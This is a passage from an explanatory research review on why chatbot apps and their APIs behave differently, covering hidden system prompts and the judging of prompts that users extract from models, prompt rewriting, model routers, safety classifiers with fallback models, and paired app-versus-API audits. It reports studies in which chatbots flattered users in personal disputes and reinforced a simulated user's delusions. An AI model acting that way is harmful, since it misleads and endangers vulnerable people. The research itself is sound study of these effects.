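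GPT-5.2 may have received a date from OpenAI and deferred to the developer, so its answer doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped sending one. A reply in the same forum thread quotes a message that the poster attributes to GPT-5.2 in the API. It has the same verbosity scale, a "Juice" value of 25, and new rules on tone, which tell the model to engage warmly, avoid sycophantic flattery, and never open with phrases such as "Great question". The message presents these as defaults that developers can override. A researcher measuring flattery through the API with an empty system prompt would leave the defaults in place, and might attribute to GPT-5.2's training the restraint that OpenAI had requested in the message.

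OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Besides making the general statement in the Model Spec, OpenAI advises developers in its GPT-5.5 guide to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has the current UTC date. The evidence for the verbosity line, the "Juice" values and the rules on tone comes from users' reports. None of this evidence shows what later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol receive. A researcher can at least ask the model for the date in an otherwise empty request before describing her API condition as having no instructions.

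### Judging a recovered prompt

When a product's system prompt is unpublished, the only evidence of its wording is often text that users have extracted from the model. This text can be useful, but the model may have generated a plausible prompt rather than reproduced the real one.

Agreement between separate sessions makes a text more credible, especially on details that nobody would guess. Two sessions could easily both produce "You are a helpful assistant", but they are unlikely to produce the same odd word and number by chance. The GPT-5 texts agree fairly well on such details. The two from August 2025 share a distinctive sentence about code having to parse the model's output, and the definitions of the verbosity scale reappear almost word for word in the GPT-5.2 text six months later. However, the people who posted them may have read one another's posts, and earlier leaks may have entered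 the training data. Repetition shows that the model reliably produces the text, which it could also do by reproducing its training data. The date is better evidence because anyone can check it against a calendar.

The copies can also differ from the original for ordinary reasons. A collector may have tidied the text. After *Claude's system prompt* (Breunig, 2025) discussed a recovered Claude prompt, the collector, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, wrote to Breunig that he had edited files to make them more "human-readable", and pointed to the one closest to the original. A copy may also be accurate but out of date. Anthropic's page has one Opus 5 prompt from 30 October 2026 and another from 9 November, and they differ even on which safety measures Claude should attribute to a related model. Two conflicting copies may both be genuine if the users were in different test groups or had different features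 switched on.

A recovered prompt can therefore suggest an explanation for a behaviour, which a researcher can test by pasting the text into an API call and seeing whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the prompt can produce the behaviour, but the test doesn't show that the app was using that prompt on the day of the study.

### Prompt rewriting

In all these cases, the provider adds text and leaves the user's words intact. Some products replace the words. When OpenAI brought its image generator DALL·E 3 to the API in late 2023, its documentation described the process roughly as follows:

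1. The developer sends a description, such as "a photo of a nurse".
2. A language model rewrites it, for safety reasons and to add detail.
3. The image model receives the rewritten description and draws the picture.
4. The API returns the picture with a field called "revised_prompt", which contains the rewritten text.

Developers could not switch the rewriting off. OpenAI suggested a sentence they could add asking for the prompt to be left unchanged, but this was only a request to the rewriting model. OpenAI's later image tool, which a general language model calls during a conversation, also revises the prompt and returns the revised text.

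Suppose a bias study requests "a photo of a nurse" many times and counts how many pictures show women. It measures an average, like the refusal rate of an app with two hidden system prompts:

P(woman | original prompt) = Σ P(r | original prompt) × P(woman | r)

where r is one rewritten prompt. The first factor belongs to the language model that rewrites, and the second to the image model. To use invented numbers, say the rewriting model specifies a man in 40 per cent of cases and a woman in another 40 per cent, and leaves the sex open in the rest. If the image model always follows a specified sex and draws a woman 95 per cent of the time when the prompt leaves it open, women appear in 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 59 per cent of the pictures. The study would report a fairly even balance, even though the image model draws almost nothing but female nurses when left to itself.

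A researcher who saves the revised prompts can separate the two factors. She can count how often the rewriting model specifies a sex, then look at the pictures made from prompts where it didn't. She still can't tell from these pictures what the image model would have drawn from her original five words, because the rewriting model may have added a hospital ward, a uniform or an age that affects the result.

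Research tools, which search the web for several minutes and write a report, can also rewrite questions. In its 2025 guide to deep research, OpenAI described three steps in ChatGPT: an intermediate model asks the user to clarify the question, an intermediate model turns the question and answers into a more detailed prompt, and then the research model starts work. The API version left out the first two steps, so developers who wanted them had to build them.

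If someone typed "Do immigrants raise crime?" into both ChatGPT and the API, the API's research model received those four words, while ChatGPT's received a longer brief written by another model. That brief might specify countries, types of crime or a preference for official statistics. If the ChatGPT report then cited more government sources, the rewriting model could have caused the difference by adding that preference to the brief. A researcher who wanted to test the research model itself would have to write one detailed brief and send it through the API each time. If she wanted to test what ChatGPT's users get, she would have to leave the rewriting in place and decide beforehand how to answer the clarifying questions, because her answers become part of the prompt.

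## Developers' documents on routers, safety classifiers and fallback models

The software in front of a model can also pass the user's words, unaltered, to a different model. Developers describe two ways in which they do this deliberately. A router picks a model for each request, and a safety classifier stops a request, or a half-written reply, after which a fallback model may take over. (A request can also reach the wrong model through a fault, and a third-party host may covertly substitute a cheaper one, but developers' documents are little help with either.)

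| Mechanism | In the chat app | In the API | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router (August 2025) | Chooses a model for each request in ChatGPT | Absent, because the caller names the model | Little, since it works behind the scenes |
| Routing of sensitive messages (in tests, September 2025) | Overrides the user's choice of model in ChatGPT | Announced only for ChatGPT | The model's name, if the user asks |
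| Fallback after a classifier's block (Claude, 2026) | Automatic in Anthropic's apps | Only if the caller turns it on | The API names the model that answered; Claude Code notes the switch in a log |

### The router in ChatGPT

At launch, the name GPT-5 covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model for harder ones (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on signals such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

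The wording of a prompt can therefore determine which model answers it. A researcher who tests whether adding "think hard about this" improves ChatGPT's answers may be comparing two different models. Because OpenAI keeps training the router, the same prompt may also go to a different model a month later, even if neither model has changed.

Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answer the remaining questions. In the system card's results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55 per cent right without web access and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent. The mini model also gave fewer wrong answers (26 per cent against 40), because it declined to answer about half the questions. Someone who worked through a long questionnaire in one sitting might mistake the switch for GPT-5 becoming less knowledgeable and more likely to decline questions as a session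 goes on. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries per three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit, to respect the providers' limits and avoid bot detection. This should also make a switch to a mini model less likely.

OpenAI's API gave developers direct access to gpt-5-thinking and two smaller versions of it. A result for gpt-5-thinking therefore covers only part of what ChatGPT's users received as "GPT-5". The system card reports scores for each model separately, and readers can't use those scores to work out how the routed product behaves without knowing how often the router picks each model.

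### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced a second kind of routing. ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they apply safety guidelines more consistently.

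Tests had started by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted that the system might switch models mid-chat on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

The Decoder reported that users got no other notice. It also described an analysis by a user called Lex, who found that harmless personal prompts and prompts about the model's own persona or awareness often went to a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users thought that a second variant handled prompts about possibly illegal matters. These details come from users, and OpenAI may have changed the triggers since. But if Lex was right, a researcher who selected GPT-4o that autumn and asked about its awareness may have published another model's answer as GPT-4o's.

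Asking ChatGPT which model is active may not reveal which model wrote the previous reply. ChatGPT routes each message separately, so a neutral follow-up question could go back to the default model, and the answer would then name the default model.

This kind of routing also complicates research on distressed users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with API endpoints in conversations about psychosis, mania and conspiracy theories. They assumed that the app and the API used identical base models, because OpenAI's documentation presents those endpoints as a way to evaluate the chat models. The assumption was reasonable, but these topics are the most likely to trigger the safety router. If the router was active during their app tests, it may have replaced the selected model for some messages.

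### How routing can create a topic effect

Consider two invented models. Model A flatters the user in 10 per cent of its replies and model B in 60 per cent, whatever the topic. A product sends half of all emotional prompts to B and everything else to A. The flattery rates in the product are then:

P(flattery | emotional prompt) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

P(flattery | any other prompt) = 1 × 10% = 10%

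A researcher who selected A would report that it flatters people three and a half times as often when they are upset, although the topic doesn't change how often either model flatters. Her result would still be correct for the product, because its upset users do get more flattery.

In the earlier example with two hidden system prompts, the mixture was the same for every question, so topics could look different only if the model itself treated them differently. Here the mixture depends on the topic, and the researcher can't remove the effect by randomising the order of her prompts or using more accounts, because the emotional prompts will still go to B half the time.

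If she can see which model wrote each reply, she can separate the replies and will find rates of 10 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B on every topic. If she can't, she can repeat each emotional prompt many times. The rates would be near 10 per cent for some prompts and near 60 for others if the router always sent the same prompt to the same model. A router that chose at random each time would produce about 35 per cent for every emotional prompt, just as a single model with a real topic effect would. In that case, she would have to test A and B separately through an API, if the provider offers both there.

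### Blocks, cut-offs and refusals

A safety classifier typically scores how likely a text is to fall into a forbidden category, and other software acts when the score passes a threshold. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop the reply partway.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories in which the classifiers on its late-2026 models can decline an API request:

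- cyber harm, such as developing malware
- biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its reply
- other harms that its usage policy covers

Harmless work can trigger most of these, and the third and fourth can affect ordinary AI research. Experimenters often have a model fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, which Anthropic lists as a common cause of blocks in the fourth category. If only one condition of an experiment included a scratchpad, that condition could show more refusals whatever the topic.

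Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output if the request falls into the second, third or fourth category, where the company measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for such requests in the other two categories, which suggests that the classifiers block harmless requests more often there.

A blocked request and a refusal that the model writes can look alike in a spreadsheet of results, but they are evidence about different things:

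| What happened | Text that the caller receives | Anthropic's API record | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | A refusal in words | Normal end of reply | The weights' response to the whole input |
| A classifier blocked the request | None | "Refusal", no output tokens, usually a category | The classifier's decision |
| A classifier cut off the reply | The start of an answer | "Refusal" after some output | The model had begun to answer, and the classifier stopped it |
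| A fallback model answered | A complete answer | Normal end, with the second model's name | The classifier's decision and the second model's behaviour |

A study that counts every empty or broken-off reply as a refusal by the model will misclassify the cases in the third row, where the model was complying.

OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to give "safe-completions", replies that are as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of either complying fully or refusing. Such a model may answer a question about a dangerous biological technique by explaining the general idea and leaving out the details. A researcher counting refusals would record this as an ordinary answer, even though training has restricted it.

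Sometimes two named models differ mainly in their classifiers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, describes Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with added guardrails for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its output). If Fable 5 refuses a question about viruses and Mythos 5 answers it, the guardrails are a more likely explanation than the weights.

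### Fallback in the app and the API

The same classifier decision can produce different results in an app and through an API. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent prompts flagged by Fable 5's classifiers to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The API returned a refusal unless the caller had enabled fallback. A researcher who asked both the same question about malware could get a full reply from the app and only a refusal from the API. She might conclude that the app has looser safety rules, even though the classifier made the same decision both times.

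According to Anthropic's later documentation, the outcome also depends on the category. In the API's default fallback mode, a blocked request goes to whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category. If it recommends none, the refusal stands.

Refusals can also depend on which company hosts the model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and the life sciences on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and warns of "materially higher" refusal rates than on earlier Claude models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, can turn on fallback for such refusals only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock and on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. A study run with fallback on Anthropic's API could therefore get answers where a repeat on Bedrock with the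 same Inspect settings would get refusals.

### What "with fallback" means in a benchmark

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* lists the model as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". "Max" is the reasoning effort, and "Opus 4.8 Fallback" means that Opus 4.8 could answer when a classifier blocked Fable 5. The label "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)" also indicates a fallback but doesn't name the model. The fallback could be Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, since Anthropic's *Fallback credit* permits both for Opus 5.5.

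If each task counts equally and one model answers it from start to finish, the score is:

score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

Here f is the share of tasks that went to the fallback model, b is the fallback model's accuracy on those tasks, and a is the named model's accuracy on the rest. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures sets b to zero.

Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered 9 per cent of the questions. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself was between 48 and 58 per cent, depending on how many Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46 per cent on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the questions it answered for Fable 5, Fable 5's own accuracy was about 54 per cent, so the fallback probably made little difference to the score.

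The way refusals were counted made a large difference on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The Batch reports that Vals AI, another benchmarking company, scored Fable 5 at 93.18 per cent with fallback, in second place. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56 per cent, in 94th place. If the two scores differ only in how refusals count, Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because nobody outside Anthropic saw its answers to the blocked questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered the score by only 0.22 points, so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

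A third option is to score only the tasks that the named model handled alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, did this because Claude Code sometimes switched models in the middle of a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Claude Code had switched to Opus 4.8. The gap doesn't measure the difference between the two models, because the classifiers determined which tasks fell into each group and the diverted tasks may have been harder.

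The Batch concludes that Anthropic's safeguards have made direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities "impossible", which is true for the blocked questions but too strong for the rest. It also notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so the fallback share f can change while the weights stay the same. The share also depends on the prompts. Anthropic put fallback at under 5 per cent of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis recorded it in about 8 per cent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions.

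### What the records reveal

Anthropic's API response names the model that produced the reply. It also marks any handover to another model, normally with the category that triggered it, and lists every attempt. A researcher who saves the whole response can usually work out which model answered, if she trusts the provider's labels.

A program that saves only part of the response can record the wrong model. Many programs stream replies, receiving the text piece by piece. If a classifier stops a streamed reply partway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, but the model name at the start of the stream is still that of the first model. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again. Two laboratories could therefore send the same prompt and get replies composed in different ways if one streams and the other doesn't.

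After a fallback, the API also stores a record of which model answered for about an hour. Later turns in the conversation can go straight to that model, without a new block or a handover marker. One flagged message early in a twenty-turn experiment could result in Opus 4.8 writing most of the replies. Anthropic identifies the conversation by a code computed from its opening text and shares this record across a customer's organisation, so repeated trials with identical openings could affect one another.

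Evaluators report blocks in different ways. By default, UK AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, records a classifier's refusal as "content_filter" and still scores the task, typically as zero. UK AISI warns that this zero looks the same as a genuine failure. Evaluators can instead make the task fail with an error, or turn on fallback, in which case Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered. A classifier can also block the grader, the model that marks the replies, so evaluators have to check for blocks there too.

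Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its methodology that blocked questions may lower a proprietary model's score, but considers the effect immaterial. That may be true of its index as a whole, but Vals AI's results on GPQA show that the effect can be large on a single test. Fallback may also be on when a model's label doesn't mention it. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives "Opus 5 (max)" a score of 61, and notes only at the end of its list of model details that Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback in those runs.

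## Tests that send the same prompts to the app and the API

Developers' documents describe what can come between a prompt and a model, but not how much it changes the answers. Researchers can measure the total effect with a paired test, in which they send the same prompts through the app and the API and score both sets of replies the same way. Such a test can show that the two routes differ, but not which layer is responsible.

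Periti, Dubossarsky and Tahmasebi (2024) ran an early test in *Dawn of Justice for Semantic Change Detection*. They gave GPT-3.5 pairs of texts from different periods that shared a word, and asked whether the word meant the same in both. GPT-3.5 did better through the API than on ChatGPT's website (August 2023 version). But they ran each type of prompt only once on the website because the work was slow, and they used a single chat for each run, so earlier questions could affect later answers.

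### The Stanford audit

Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, carried out a much larger test between 6 March and 24 May 2026. They covered seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash. They used nine benchmarks, six of them in a shortened form because app tests are slow. These are the average scores of the seven systems:

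| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | API | App | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 145 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 237 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 93 | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 96 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 154 | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
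| WinoGrande | Which of two options fits a blank | 133 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 200 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 200 | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| AITA | Sycophancy in personal disputes | 100 pairs | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

Wang and colleagues created new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and ran every item five times on each route, rotating the app runs among accounts. Their software typed the questions into the chat box because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment. It waited until every browser window and API program was ready, then submitted all the prompts within seconds, so a provider's update between two days of testing would be unlikely to affect only one route.

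The same scoring software then extracted the answers from both sets of replies. It left out the 0.1 per cent of replies, including refusals, in which it found no answer, so the audit is almost entirely about wrong answers. Other researchers have audited refusals.

According to the paper's main text, each question went into a new chat, but according to an appendix, later BBQ questions were asked in the same conversation as earlier ones. Sharing a conversation probably made little difference to the BBQ scores. When Wang and colleagues retested two systems with a new conversation for every question, Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1 per cent instead of 84.0, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7 instead of 93.9.

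### How large the accuracy gap was

To estimate the average gap, Wang and colleagues gave each reply a score of 1 or 0 and fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

score = baseline + b × route + benchmark + system + item

Here "route" is 1 for the API and 0 for the app, and the last three terms account for differences in benchmark difficulty, system strength and item difficulty. The coefficient b is the gap between the API and the app, which they also allowed to vary between benchmarks. They estimated b at 3.4 percentage points in the API's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6.

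In a second calculation, they resampled the items but kept the nine benchmarks fixed, and got an average API advantage of 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The first interval is much wider because it allows for the choice of benchmarks. The API's advantage on these nine benchmarks is clear, but a different nine could easily give a different average.

The sycophancy test, AITA, strongly affects this average. The mean gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.3 points. AITA is named after a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each test item pairs a post whose author was in the right, according to the forum, with a rewritten version whose author is in the wrong. A system fails the pair if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6 per cent of the pairs through the API and 44.2 per cent in the app, a gap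 of 28.4 points, the largest in the audit. The next largest gaps were 19.0 points, for Gemini 3 Flash Fast on AITA and for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande.

All seven systems had a higher average score through the API than in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. But the app did better in 7 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and 4 were tied. Two of the app's 7 leads were statistically significant, both for GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 3.0 points higher in the app on HellaSwag and 2.5 points higher on BBQ.

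The BBQ reversal is less certain than it appears. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues ran BBQ from three ChatGPT accounts with the same subscription and got 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 per cent. This spread could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it is larger than the gap between the app and the API.

The same check produced an odder result for Claude Sonnet, which scored about 84 per cent from each of three accounts but 93.1 per cent in the app in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is several times Sonnet's 1.5-point gap between the API and the app on BBQ. It could be a labelling error or a change in the product, and either would be a reason to repeat the test before relying on a gap of a point or two.

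Wang and colleagues compared the gap between the app and the API with the difference between two model versions. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction. GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between the API and the app averaged 5.0 points. The gap between the app and the API is the larger of the two only when the WinoGrande benchmark is included. Without it, that gap falls to 3.3 points and the difference between versions falls to about 4.

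### Consistency and rankings

Wang and colleagues also measured test-retest agreement, which is how often two runs of the same item are both right or both wrong. Five runs make ten pairs. If a system answers an item correctly in four of the five runs, six of the ten pairs agree, so its agreement on that item is 60 per cent. Average agreement was 96.9 per cent through the API and 94.8 per cent in the app.

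This gap partly overlaps with the gap in accuracy. If a system gets an item right with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 100 per cent when p is 1 and 82 per cent when p is 0.9. So when something in the app makes a reliably correct answer occasionally wrong, both accuracy and agreement fall.

Most of the inconsistency was in ChatGPT. Agreement was 5.6 points lower in the app for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 points lower for GPT 5.3 Instant, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 points lower for the other five systems. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking's agreement fell from 95.9 to 77.5 per cent. One possible reason is that the runs came from several ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI may have put in different test groups. That would lower agreement between runs even if every group got perfectly consistent answers. The account check on BBQ found no significant differences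 between accounts, but Wang and colleagues didn't run it on WinoGrande.

The order of the systems also differed between the API and the app. Wang and colleagues ranked all seven on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92 and 96 per cent.

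With 96 MMLU questions, each question is worth about a point, so chance alone could change the ranking of systems with such close scores. For comparison, the correlation between two separate sets of API runs would show how much the ranking can be expected to change when the route stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on WinoGrande are a clearer case. Through the API, Sonnet scored 92.4 per cent and Haiku 87.3. In the app, Sonnet scored 88.3 per cent and Haiku 89.0. Haiku's lead in the app is about one question, so it is fairer to call that result a tie, but someone using the API scores to choose between them would have expected Sonnet to be about five points better.

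### Trying to reproduce the app through the API

If the app's hidden instructions or sampling settings caused the gap, a researcher could copy them into her API requests instead of testing the app. Wang and colleagues tried this. For five of the seven systems, they put publicly circulating copies of the hidden system prompts before the questions.

Adding the system prompt brought the API's consistency close to the app's. Agreement through the API fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent in the app, and the remaining difference was not significant. For accuracy, the paper reports a mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, of 6.5 points without the prompt and 6.4 with it. These figures don't match the paper's appendix, where the 45 individual gaps average about 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it, and the paper doesn't explain why. Under either set of figures,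 the prompt did not reproduce the app's accuracy scores.

The 45 gaps look quite different when averaged with their signs. The API's lead falls from about 3.4 points without the system prompt to about 0.5 with it. Someone who checked only this average would think that the prompt had explained nearly everything. In fact the prompt moved many individual scores too far, or in the wrong direction, and the errors cancelled out:

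| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

Only the first row looks like a success, so a researcher who pastes a leaked prompt into the API can't assume that she is studying the app. The copies may have been faulty, though, and the real prompts might have worked.

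Wang and colleagues tried three temperatures and two values of top-p with four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and found no significant change in accuracy in any of the eight comparisons. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. To save time and money, they didn't run these tests on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps between the app and the API were largest.

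In their tests, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4 per cent on WinoGrande through the API with reasoning switched off. So even if the app skipped reasoning on questions that looked easy, that alone would not explain the app's score of 75.0.

The audit's most serious limit is that nobody outside the companies could confirm that the app and the API used the same weights. If a provider ran a different version in its app, perhaps one stored at lower numerical precision to save money, part of the gap would be a difference between models, and copying the app's instructions would not remove it. The audit is strong evidence that an API score can be wrong for the app, but it can't show that the app's software makes the same weights perform worse.

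Wang and colleagues also tested only one subscription per company. For ChatGPT, they used Enterprise, a plan for organisations. People on other plans may get different routing.

### The Princeton conversations

Most of those benchmark questions have a short correct answer. Kirgis and colleagues, at Princeton, instead compared the app and the API in long conversations with a simulated troubled user. A separate model, Kimi K2, played the user and was told to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking. Most of the 14 opening messages were about conspiracies or suggested mania or psychosis. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes that the lifts in the building stop at whichever floor he thinks of.

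The test covered ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the app and the API. There were 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which produced 1,120 replies. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT, using temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the replies. They looked for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and help referral, meaning advice to seek outside support). Each instance got a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. The table shows average strength per turn according to the human graders, with standard errors in brackets:

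| Model and route | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours | Help referral alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| 4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

4o showed far more negative behaviour through the API than in the app, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5, by contrast, showed more positive and slightly less negative behaviour through the API. Someone who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved its chatbot between the two models.

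The ratio of 40 is less precise than it sounds. A score of 0.02 per turn adds up to fewer than six points of strength over all 280 API replies from 4o, so a few more referrals would have halved the ratio. A safer claim is that 4o almost never suggested outside help through the API but did so fairly often in the app.

Each row of the table rests on only 14 conversations, because the 20 replies within a conversation depend on one another. If the rows are independent, the difference in 4o's negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in ChatGPT-5's help referral is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint had also behaved very differently two months earlier, so even a real reversal might hold only for that autumn.

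The human graders agreed moderately, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 across all behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. The correlation was only 0.09 for harmful advice but 0.68 for help referral, so the referral finding depends less on who did the grading than most of the others. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results stay the same whichever grader they use, including GPT-5.

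Only the first message of each conversation was the same on both routes. Kimi K2 wrote the user's later messages in response to the chatbot, so a slightly more encouraging first reply could make the simulated user more delusional and the chatbot's second reply worse. This is realistic and is what the researchers wanted to study, but it means the totals reflect both the chatbot's tendencies and the course each conversation happened to take. For 4o, the API replies were worse on delusion reinforcement and escalation at the start, but the two routes had converged by the last five turns.

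The API requests also passed through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. There is no sign that OpenRouter altered anything, but repeating the test with OpenAI's API directly would rule this out. ChatGPT's router for sensitive chats may also explain some of the app's more cautious replies, but Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot use a program to test that router at scale.

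### Questionnaires and personal accounts

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave chatbots psychological questionnaires in Russian. They queried 22 models through APIs, and to test the apps, they asked 15 people to paste the questionnaires into the chatbots they normally used. The same people also filled in the questionnaires themselves. In a comparison of seven models, the API answers scored lower than the app answers for aggression, suspicion and verbal hostility. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions.

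This is the weakest of the comparisons. The paper shows the direction of the differences in a chart but gives neither their sizes nor a significance test in the text. The API instructions were to give the first answer that came to mind, while the app instructions were to give an accurate answer that matched the model's "state". Two of the seven app models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Max, aren't on the list of models tested through APIs. The apps also had memory functions, so the answers may have reflected what each chatbot had stored about its user.

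Fedorinina and colleagues looked for that kind of personalization by comparing people's answers with those of their own chatbots. For each person, the correlation over 40 scales was between 0.44 and 0.88. Correlations this high could arise even if chatbots don't take after their users. If most people and most chatbots score high on friendliness and low on panic, any person's profile will correlate with any chatbot's.

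A better test would check whether people resemble their own chatbot more than someone else's. The anxiety and depression questionnaires come closer to this because each gives a single score, so any correlation must come from differences between people. Fedorinina and colleagues found no significant association on these questionnaires, though with 15 participants they could have missed a modest one.

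Better evidence may come from an earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo, 2025). Ho and Koyejo also worked on the Stanford audit, which summarises the study. According to that summary, the same prompt can get different responses from a stateless call, which carries no history, and a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session, because the products personalize their replies.

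Personalization confounds any comparison between API calls and real users' sessions. To separate it from the rest of the product, a researcher could ask the same question in an API call, in a new account with memory switched off, and in regular users' accounts. Suppose that 20 per cent of replies recommend seeing a doctor in the API, 30 per cent in the new account, 10 per cent in Anna's account and 50 per cent in Boris's. The difference between the API and the new account comes from something other than stored personal information. The differences between the new account and the two users' accounts may come from personalization. Because the two users' average is also 30 per cent, a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that personalization had no effect.

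The Stanford audit compared only the first two of these conditions. The 3.4-point gap it found therefore applies to an app that has no stored information about its user. The gap could be larger or smaller for someone with two years of stored conversations.

### Why one correction factor would fail

All these researchers found that results differed between the app and the API. In the Stanford audit, the gap was small on school science and large on the sycophancy test. The Princeton results also suggest that API tests can be particularly misleading about how a chatbot treats people, although GPT 5.4 Thinking's trouble with WinoGrande shows that an ordinary language puzzle can produce a large gap too.

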